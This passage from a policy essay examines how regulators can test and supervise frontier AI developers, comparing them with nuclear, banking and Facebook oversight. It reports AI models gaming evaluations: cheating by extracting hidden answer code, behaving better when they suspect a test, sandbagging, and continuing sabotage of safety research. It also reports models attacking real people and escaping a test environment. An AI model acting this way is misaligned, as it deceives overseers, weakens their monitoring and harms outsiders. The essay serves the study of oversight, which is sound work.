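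The weakness of any such plan is that the companies being judged help run and fund it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To limit this influence, FINRA gives the public more seats than the industry, currently 12 to 10. Thomas would also keep a majority of independent members, and would fund the plan through a levy on providers of computing power so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw the money. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and fund the writing of safety standards entirely from outside the industry. They also want evaluation to become a career in its own right, with rules on conflicts of interest, so that people don't treat it as a step towards a job at an AI company.

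A levy does not remove the problem Downer described, because the new body would still rely on people inside the companies. Thomas proposes that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the new body to sign off on safety evaluations. Their position would be similar to that of Boeing's delegates, paid by the company but answering partly to somebody else. The licence would at least give them a credential they could take to another employer, which might make it easier to refuse to sign. Thomas would also give them a committee with a direct line to the body's board. Boeing's delegates were already supposed to represent the FAA's interests, yet the committee that investigated Boeing found no evidence that any of the four who knew about the simulator result had passed it on.

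## Testing a model directly

The FAA relied on Boeing's delegates to tell it what had happened in Boeing's simulator. An AI regulator could instead test the model directly, since it needs only a connection to the company's computers. If hands-on access conveys what documents can't, as in premise 4, the regulator may not need anybody inside the company, though this depends heavily on what the company lets testers do.

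### What each level of access shows

In early 2024 most outside testers could only send a model questions and read its answers, which is known as black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors should also have access to the weights and internal calculations (white-box access), as well as code, training data and the company's own test results. A tester who sees only answers can't tell why the model gave them, and may never find the unusual prompt that makes it fail. Companies have since given outside testers much more access, though mostly to a few organisations and on terms the companies set.

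Even with an ordinary chat window or programming interface, a tester can get answers to questions the company didn't think of, which a report can't give her. She can follow up a strange reply, and after a few weeks she may have some of the feel for the model that the company's staff have. But refusals are hard to interpret. If the model won't answer a question about viruses, she can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

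Versions without safety refusals, often called "helpful-only" models, remove that ambiguity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave biology and cybersecurity testers its models both with and without safeguards. A panel of biologists also tried their own scenarios on a helpful-only version and scored how much it would help a novice. This level of access may be especially useful to governments, because their weapons specialists have questions too sensitive to put in a letter to a company.

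The next level is the model's raw reasoning text, which companies usually hide from customers or show only in summary. It can reveal sandbagging, where a model fails a test on purpose. Testers learn more still if they can edit the reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes such an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When the experimenters removed the model's remarks about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, inserting such remarks lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading transcripts could have shown that the remarks and the good behaviour were correlated, but not that the remarks were partly causing it.

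A tester with fine-tuning access can train the model a little further on her own examples. This helps to distinguish an ability that safety training has suppressed from one the model never had, but it is expensive. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous somebody else could make them. Few organisations outside the big companies could have repeated the work, so OpenAI had outside assessors review its methods and results over several weeks, and it changed its process in response. In this case, documents and the chance to comment on them seem to have been a decent substitute for access.

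Access to a model's internals means seeing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Anthropic used them to look for signs that Mythos Preview was treating its situation as a test. It found unspoken signs at a rate of 6.5%, but explicit statements at a rate of only 0.8%. When the company suppressed the corresponding internal signal, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have the same tools. It has an interest in wider access because it specialises in this sort of testing, but its argument is sound. Anthropic published these figures itself, but an outsider with the tools could check them or search for something Anthropic hadn't thought to look for.

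Earlier checkpoints of a model show when a behaviour appeared. With them, a tester could measure how much more often o3 remarked on being evaluated as reinforcement learning went on. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outsiders early versions of their models, but one or two pre-release checkpoints are much less informative than a series from the whole of training. A tester with the full series would still need to find out from the company's records or staff what it changed between checkpoints.

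Most of what testers learn at these levels is new facts rather than tacit knowledge passed on by a company's staff. Nobody had written these facts down because nobody had run the test, and the tester can put them in her own report. That supports premise 4 in a sense, but the tester is more like a chemist with a sample than an apprentice. Testers also gain practice. By its first trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. An engineer who has spent those years at one company may know its models far better, but she has probably had much less chance to examine its rivals' models.

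### What governments do with access

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records an early joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, before o1's release in December 2024. The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about its independence.

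The best accounts of what these bodies gain from repeated access date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May through the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. The institute looked for weaknesses, OpenAI fixed them, and the institute tested again. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its policies, and how it trained its filters. By the end, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger.

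The American testers had a similar experience with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They found two security flaws and at first thought that no attacker could exploit them. After further analysis they concluded that an attacker could, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team with only an afternoon for testing might well have reported that the flaws could not be exploited.

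Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) likewise reports that sustained work finds more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. Anthropic's staff were in touch with the government testers every day during critical periods. One finding led the company to redesign part of its safeguards rather than just patch the weakness.

These accounts come from the developers, who had reason to be polite about their partners. They also don't isolate the effect of time, because the testers received unusual access and many documents as well. Anthropic gave them design details, lists of known weaknesses and its internal rules on content, and says that this saved them from "searching blindly". A tester with access but no documents would have wasted weeks, so a regulator shouldn't treat access and documents as alternatives.

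Testers most clearly need repeated access when they check a repair. In April 2026, UK AISI found a serious weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards with only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version before release, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained. The public had to take the company's word, even though a capable government tester had just been working on the model.

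All of this access was voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Neither side explained why. A few weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, most of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside testing of that kind. Anthropic may have declined because it wanted to avoid a repeat, but a tester who depends on an invitation can't rule out a less innocent reason. The institute did get to test the next model, Mythos 5.2, before its release.

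OpenAI accepted a government access process that delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, but wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without an invitation from the company. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company is complying when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

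That is a much stronger position than the British one, at least on paper. But the law treats evaluation as a fallback for when documents fall short, and it mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission would also find it harder to compel engineers to cooperate in weekly meetings than to compel a company to open an interface.

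### Three answers from the same test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how far good access can fall short. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version with fewer safeguards, the raw reasoning text, a guide to setting the model up as an agent, and updated written answers about its safety practices. METR wanted to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

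The model cheated in METR's tests at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore had to decide how to score the runs with cheating, and the choice greatly changed the result.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
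|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. Excluding attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

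METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. So even after testing the model directly, METR relied partly on what the company had told it. It isn't clear that more access of the same kind would have helped, because the problems were with the tasks and how the model approached them.

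The access was still useful. If OpenAI had published only the 11.3-hour figure, readers would not have known how much it depended on one scoring rule. METR also learned that the model misbehaved fairly openly. This reassured METR because it meant that OpenAI's monitoring could catch bad behaviour and that the company would share what it caught. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

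METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. It also says the public shouldn't mistake the exercise for formal oversight. A government tester acting under a law like the EU's would be in a better position than METR was.

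### When the model expects a test

A model has evaluation awareness if it can tell a test from real use. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this lets some models adjust their answers to look less capable or better behaved than they are. UK AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) wrote that some were weakening faster than expected. Evaluation awareness has become common. In 96% of cases in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

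A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring the effect. It used the model's internals to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. The experiment on o3 did measure this, but o3 is an older model, and a newer one may not react as strongly.

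An outside tester can underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it takes for real work and in 0.2% of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96% of a tester's tasks, she will see misbehaviour in 0.04 × 2% + 0.96 × 0.2%, or about 0.27% of them. The company's staff, who give it ordinary work that it seldom suspects, will see a rate close to 2%, about seven times as high. Running ten times as many tests would make the tester's estimate more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

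In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to test whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any model. When sabotage was already under way, Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 3% of the time, but Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may be better behaved, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test, and we can't tell which from the scores.

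Staff have an advantage here because nobody designed their work as a test. But they don't see exactly the same behaviour as customers do. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that in August 2026 the research organisation Transluce found that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. With employees of AI companies, they tended to answer more cautiously and reason more critically. The effects were small on average, but newer models' reasoning no longer showed that they had recognised the person. Ordinary work also rarely gives a model the chance to do serious harm, which is why people build artificial tests.

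Awareness of a test doesn't always improve behaviour. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes simulations of the incident in which the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. Testers can therefore still learn a lot when a model fails, but a pass is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

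Better access could restore some of a passed test's value as evidence. With the tools that Anthropic uses on its own models, an outside tester could suppress a model's internal signs of suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. The tester would then depend on those tools working as the company believes they do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples of real use don't help anyone anticipate new problems.

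An agency could combine the two by taking the opening of a real job from the company's records, changing one detail to create a temptation, and letting the model continue. The model would have less evidence that it was being tested because most of the job would be genuine. To build such a test, the agency would need the company's records of internal work and someone who knew what an ordinary job there looked like, so access through a programming interface would not be enough.

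## On-site inspectors in nuclear power, banking and social media

An agency that wants to know what an ordinary job at a company looks like can send its own officials to work there. The United States has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the 1970s, and for years it kept teams of supervisors inside its largest banks. France tried a short, voluntary version at Facebook in 2019. These officials had roughly the access that premise 4 describes, and their experience is the best evidence about regulatory capture, one of the drawbacks in premise 5.

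### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Its inspectors used to travel from regional offices and spend only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working*, a review from the early years of the resident inspector programme. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial in 1974 in which inspectors lived near the plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* says that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island sped up the programme, and that every operating site had a resident inspector by 1981.

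The NRC generally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. Federal rules require the company to give them office space and the same access to the plant as its own employees, and forbid its staff to tell others that an inspector has arrived. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, the inspectors' daily routine is to visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch operators at work, walk around the plant, and observe tests and repairs of important equipment.

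Residents report to a regional office, and the agency decides what to do about their findings. It can fine a company or order it to shut a reactor down, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2004 that the NRC had issued only one order to shut down an operating plant in 28 years. It issued that order in 1987, after discovering that control-room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Operators don't record in the logbook that they slept, so a colleague has to report them or an inspector has to visit at night. The NRC tells residents to spend at least 50 hours a year at each site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, which is only about 1% of those hours.

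A resident can stay at one site for at most seven years, and NRC residents also inspect other sites to help them stay objective. Many leave well before the limit. According to the NRC (1997), ordinary residents had been at their current sites for an average of 1.4 years when surveyed, and senior residents for 2.1. Their full stays would have been longer, but many must still have been learning about their sites at the time.

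The COVID-19 pandemic gave some idea of how much of this work requires being at the plant. In 2020 the NRC's 130 resident inspectors worked from home and made regular site visits, RadWaste Monitor reported. Gibbs, in *Lessons Learned and Best Practices on Oversight of Operating Reactors*, says the agency expected them on site about every three business days. Between visits, they tracked conditions and planned work by using the companies' databases and talking to plant staff, according to the NRC. The agency had to postpone a few inspections, including parts of those it does during refueling shutdowns.

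The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judged that its oversight during the pandemic had been good enough, but concluded that there was "no suitable remote substitute" for some of what inspectors do on site. In its *Audit of the NRC's Pandemic Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC Office of the Inspector General agreed that the agency had adapted well, but said it should consider whether the changes had affected inspection results. A drop in the number of problems found could mean that the plants were running well, or that inspectors missed problems because they were working from home.

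### Rust at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor when the nozzle tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor vessel's head. The only thing still holding in the high-pressure water there was a stainless-steel lining less than a quarter of an inch thick, which was not designed for that purpose.

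The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. According to GAO, they had seen plenty of signs. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system had risen from about 0.06 gallons a minute to between 0.15 and 0.25, even after the company repaired a faulty valve. The agency didn't pursue the leak because the limit was one gallon a minute. Boric acid built up on the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before 1998. The company cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and came to treat this as routine maintenance. Rust particles collected in the filters of the radiation monitors. NRC inspectors noted some of these problems in 1999 and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

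A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor head. The inspector didn't remember the report, but told GAO that he wouldn't have considered it significant, because he didn't know then what rust and acid there might mean. The other inspector said he would probably have assumed that the company would clean the head before restarting the reactor. The company recorded that it had cleaned the head, but it hadn't finished the job.

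The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the agency and the industry could have prevented the damage. It found that the senior resident inspector knew about the deposits at the start of the 2000 shutdown but did not tell his supervisor or follow up.

Some people at the NRC knew from tests that leaking acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small to measure directly. The resident inspectors didn't know this, and few of the agency's staff had heard of the results. The regional inspector who oversaw the company's examination of the head in 2000 was unaware of the NRC's own bulletins on acid corrosion. Staff told GAO that they had little time for the agency's technical reports, which they found too long and detailed. New rules in 2000 also kept minor issues out of inspection reports, so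 the leaks no longer appeared in them.

The resident inspectors had seen the rust, and the specialists could have told them what it meant. This was relational knowledge within a single agency, so a phone call might have been enough to pass it on. Being on site gave the residents facts that headquarters lacked, but they didn't learn from it which facts were signs of danger. Much like the company's staff, they came to see frequently clogged filters as normal for the plant.

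Headquarters eventually prompted the discovery. After inspections revealed serious cracks at a similar plant in South Carolina, the NRC asked companies with vulnerable reactors to inspect them by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's planned shutdown in the spring, and the agency compromised on mid-February. The NRC later estimated that the reactor head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

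One bad case can't show that resident inspectors are useless. Investigators write long reports about the leaks inspectors miss, but not about the ones inspectors spot and get fixed the same week. The regional office was also short of staff and busy with plants it thought were in worse shape. The NRC kept its resident inspectors, and its *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* records that senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations.

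### Teams assigned to one bank

Bank supervisors check whether a bank has followed the rules, but they can also demand almost any document, question staff and judge whether the bank manages its risks sensibly. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises the biggest firms. In 2014 each of these firms had its own team of 8 to 21 people, with an average of 12. About nine more people, who specialized in particular risks such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, also worked on the typical firm.

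The head of a team deals directly with the bank's chief executive and board. Other members follow the bank's finances, main lines of business or management. They also meet colleagues from other teams every week, so someone who sees an odd practice at one bank can ask whether other banks do it too. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has fewer chances to make such comparisons.

For years these teams had offices inside the banks, which gave them easy access to senior managers and internal computer systems. They have since moved out, and better technology has made it easier to use the banks' systems remotely. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has tended to keep examiners permanently at the largest ones, while British regulators tend not to. Experienced regulators therefore disagree about how much it matters where examiners work.

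Team members can stay with one firm for at most five years, except in special circumstances, but the heads of teams at the largest firms stayed an average of 2.3 years. If it takes a year to get to know a huge bank, someone who leaves after 2.3 years has spent more than 40% of that time learning.

### Whether closer supervision lowers risk

The effect of bank supervision is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks. A simple comparison of banks that receive more and less supervision would therefore make supervision look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses a method that avoids this problem.

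The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each. The third-largest bank in one district will therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size and business that ranks fifteenth in a district full of big banks. Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, estimates that a bank in its district's top five gets 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than a similar bank outside the top five.

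Hirtle and colleagues compared matched banks that received different amounts of supervisory attention. Those that received more had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their total lending, and steadier earnings. The gap widened in bad times, when a failure would do the most harm. A 20% increase in supervisory hours went with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile, which protected a bank from failure about as well as raising its capital by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The more closely supervised banks were no less profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

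This supports close supervision in general, though the matched banks may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. All three researchers also worked for the New York Fed, which had an interest in the result.

The study is much weaker evidence for premise 4, because it measured how many hours supervisors spent on a bank, not where they spent them or what they learned. Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervisors may give a bank's own risk managers more influence, or pass on good practice from other banks. Supervisors could do either without gaining any tacit knowledge. For example, a risk manager who can say "the Fed will ask about this" may win an argument even if the Fed's team doesn't understand the trade very well.

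Hirtle and colleagues cite research which found that after regulators closed local offices, nearby banks took more risk and made less money. Distance seems to have mattered, but the closures may also have reduced the total attention those banks received, since an examiner who has to drive four hours to a bank will probably go less often.

### JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on the "London Whale" trades in credit derivatives, which are bets on whether companies will repay their debts. The OCC had dozens of examiners working inside the bank. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that JPMorgan had left the portfolio containing these trades out of routine reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had not objected to incomplete reports or investigated when the trading unit repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits.

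The examiners worked in New York and the traders in London, so in a sense the examiners weren't on site. A big company has many sites, and its riskiest work may be happening at a different one from the inspectors. Similarly, an inspector at an AI company could sit with the safety team while another team in the same building trained a model she had never heard of.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York Fed staff had identified risks in the trading unit years before the losses. They planned to examine the unit but never did, and they didn't discuss the risks with the OCC. A reorganisation in 2011 then moved people to other jobs, and much of what they knew about the unit left with them. Rotation is supposed to keep supervisors independent, but here so many moves at once helped the New York Fed lose track of risks it had already identified.

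Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had written to the bank about weaknesses in its management and in its plans for a sudden loss of deposits. When it collapsed, it had 31 unresolved findings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had started to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, in 2022 but hadn't finished it.

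The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did see problems, they didn't make the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff described pressure to collect more evidence before they acted, though they already had much of what they needed in writing. Another year inside the bank would have taught them more about it but would not have given them more power to act.

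Lawmakers and agency heads also decide how closely inspectors examine companies. Bloomberg Law's *Some Large Regional Banks Face Lighter Touch in OCC Shake-Up* (2025) reported that the OCC was raising the thresholds for its toughest examinations, which could ease oversight for some of the largest regional banks.

### Ten officials at Facebook

France's experiment at Facebook began with a deal between President Emmanuel Macron and Mark Zuckerberg, the company's head. Facebook would let French officials see how it dealt with hate speech, and they would use what they learned to propose new rules. The French team had ten members, including computer scientists, lawyers and people who worked on cybercrime. In January and February 2019 they spent several working days with the company in Paris, in Dublin, where it has its European headquarters, and at a centre in Barcelona where moderators review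 posts.

Facebook's staff presented their rules, procedures and resources for moderation, and explained the basic principles of the algorithms that detect hateful posts and decide what users see. But the French government's final report on the mission, *Creating a French framework to make social media platforms more accountable* (2019), says that the officials received no particularly detailed information and nothing truly confidential. It attributes this to the short time, the lack of a legal framework and the limits of Facebook's openness.

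Serge Abiteboul, a computer scientist on the mission, was more positive in a talk transcribed in SNV's *How social media could be regulated* (2019). He said that the officials got most of the information they wanted, though they sometimes had to insist. The two accounts could both be true if the officials wanted only limited information. They did not ask for the data used to train Facebook's algorithms because it was too big for them to use, and there were too few of them to examine the code in depth.

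They did want estimates of how accurately algorithms and users' reports identified harmful posts, but they couldn't get them from Facebook. An engineer at a different company told Abiteboul off the record that algorithms had become better than users at this. Facebook's estimates would have mattered a good deal to anyone writing rules, and a written disclosure of half a page could have contained them.

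During the Barcelona visit, the moderators seemed very happy. The officials later read a press report that gave a quite different picture of moderators in Phoenix, and wondered which was true. An announced visit of a few hours is poor evidence of how people work at a site, which is why nuclear inspectors have free access to the plant.

The visits did teach the officials something about judging posts. Facebook showed them a borderline post and asked what they would do with it. Abiteboul thought Facebook's rules required the company to block it. Two lawyers on the mission argued for ten minutes about whether the post was illegal in France, and concluded that only a court could decide. Working through a case like that probably gives a better feel for moderation than reading the rules, but the officials could have done it without a visit if Facebook had emailed them the post.

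The mission mainly asked for a legal right to information. It wanted a regulator that could demand whatever information it needed, audit how companies moderate posts, test their algorithms and use accounts under borrowed names. The officials thought the limits on what they saw had not affected their conclusions, because they had come to design a system of regulation, not to judge Facebook. A regulator judging the company's performance could not have assumed that those limits made no difference.

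### How inspectors come to think like the inspected

Capture can be material or cultural. Material capture works through rewards, such as the hope of a well-paid job at the firm. Cultural capture is harder to notice. An official spends every day with clever, friendly people who know more than she does, and gradually comes to share their view of what is normal and which worries are silly, perhaps without ever doing anything she thinks is wrong.

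Some of what looks like cultural capture is the outcome hoped for in premise 4. An official who has absorbed the staff's shared standard of "good enough" can predict their decisions well, but she may have stopped asking whether the standard is too low. Polanyi's apprentices picked up their master's rules, and presumably his bad habits, without noticing.

The best-known evidence comes from the New York Fed, whose president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, in 2009 to help find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, weakened their objections to reach consensus, and were afraid to speak up. One employee recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Supervisors also had a practical reason to stay on good terms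 with the banks, because they depended on them for information.

In a later dispute, Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had posted to Goldman Sachs, claimed that the Fed fired her in 2012 because she wouldn't soften a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded 46 hours of meetings. The Fed denied her claim, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

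Beim relied on interviews at one institution after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations. He had no comparison group of supervisors who did the same job from their own offices, so his report can't show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks. Capture is also hard for outsiders to tell apart from ignorance or overwork. Davis-Besse's inspectors trusted the company to clean the reactor head, but that may have been because they had too much to do.

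Peter Wills, whose 2025 paper proposes bank-style supervision for frontier AI developers, lists the usual remedies. Agencies can rotate supervisors at least every five years and impose cooling-off periods of several years. They can examine the same issue at several firms at once, which makes it easier to notice when what one firm considers normal is unusual. They can also have outsiders review the supervisors' work, give two agencies overlapping responsibilities, hire people with different outlooks, or appoint someone to argue the other side.

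All of these safeguards have drawbacks. Rotation loses knowledge of the firm, and cooling-off periods discourage applicants. Overlapping agencies may each assume that the other is watching, as the OCC and the New York Fed perhaps did at JPMorgan. Outside review seems the most useful for AI, because a reviewer who had never met the company's staff could re-examine a few of a supervisor's decisions each year and see whether they agreed. It would also help because supervisors promise firms confidentiality in order to get sensitive information, which leaves the public little chance of noticing when supervisors are too lenient.

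Wills also lists moving traditional on-site work off site. This may reduce the capture described in premise 5, but the agency would lose some of the closeness described in premise 4.

### Supervision without a desk at the company

Building on Wills's work, Michael Bennett argues that supervisors of AI companies need wide rights to information and the discretion to decide what to investigate and how to respond, and that these matter more than sitting in a company's offices. Wills suggests that supervisors should be able to block, delay, change or reverse the release of a model. Bennett adds that supervision should be continuous, with a steady flow of data, regular meetings and occasional deeper investigations, because trouble can develop between scheduled inspections. He also argues that the same people should follow one company long enough to know its systems, habits and staff.

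He treats physical presence as a practical detail. Nuclear inspectors need it because pumps and pipes are in a particular place, whereas a bank's risks are mostly in its records. He expects AI to be more like banking, except that supervisors should probably do any work involving a model's weights at the company's offices, to avoid creating another copy that someone could steal.

Bennett accepts that a company's staff can always talk privately in person, and that even a large team of supervisors has to rely on the company to sort and summarise its information. He answers that every kind of regulation has these problems, and that they are smaller for supervisors who can ask for anything. His answer seems right about deliberate concealment, but it helps less with things that nobody at the company has noticed, because a supervisor can't ask for them by name.

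He also doubts that supervisors would need to see training algorithms, which are commercially sensitive. He is probably right about most techniques for making training cheaper. But the environments that rewarded Anthropic's model for guessing credentials were part of its training, and a supervisor who had agreed not to examine training methods might not have heard about them. It would be safer to let supervisors see such material at the company but forbid them to take copies.

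The cost looks manageable, since Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. If five companies each had 21 people assigned to them, as the average large bank in New York does, the total would be 105. If a fifth of them were engineers who cost $1 million a year each and the others cost $200,000, the staff would cost about $38 million a year, excluding computing and offices. The NRC's 2004 budget was $626 million, mostly from fees on the companies it regulated.

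### What being there adds

These failures give little support to the idea that officials mainly need to be closer to what they regulate. The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were on site but didn't understand what they were seeing. The examiners at JPMorgan were inside the bank but not where the trades were made, and they did not follow up on warnings they received. San Francisco's supervisors saw the problems but were slow to act. In each case the agency could have done much better with information it already had or could have demanded.

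An inspector's presence is most useful for noticing things that leave no record. At a nuclear plant these include a strange noise, a puddle or a sleeping operator. An AI company has fewer of them, because most of the work happens on computers and AI agents leave transcripts. But a supervisor might still see testers restart a stalled model and count only the successful runs, or notice that the one person who objected to a release has stopped coming to meetings. She could see the first in a day or two, but the second would take months, because she would have to know who usually came.

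Regular contact can also help an inspector judge whom to believe, as it helped Collins with his physicists. Some of that contact could be by phone, but people are often franker over lunch than on a recorded call, and the Frenchman got his best answer about algorithms from an engineer speaking off the record. None of the studies measures how much of this supervisors lose when they move out of a bank.

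The NRC's pandemic schedule suggests a sensible compromise. A supervisor could work mostly from the agency's offices, with direct access to the company's records, and visit the company unannounced every few days. Colleagues at the agency who followed other companies could tell her when something was unusual. A team could spend longer on site during a major training run or just before a release, when staff make decisions quickly and have less time to write them down. If a permanent desk then proved worthwhile, the agency could ask for one, provided the law already gave it the right to enter.

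## Outside assessors working inside AI developers

Embedded assessors, rather than officials, were the first to try this at AI companies. They belong to independent, usually non-governmental organisations and work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. The developer invites them, negotiates the terms and can decline to have them back. Their visits are the first real trials of premise 4 in AI, but there have been few so far, and the finished ones were short.

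### Three weeks and six days

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the tester found weaknesses, some of them hard to guess without knowing the company's systems.

The next visit followed the July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. People from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August to find out how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had far more material than a few people could read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This unreliability is a reason to doubt that automated searches of transcripts could replace inspectors.

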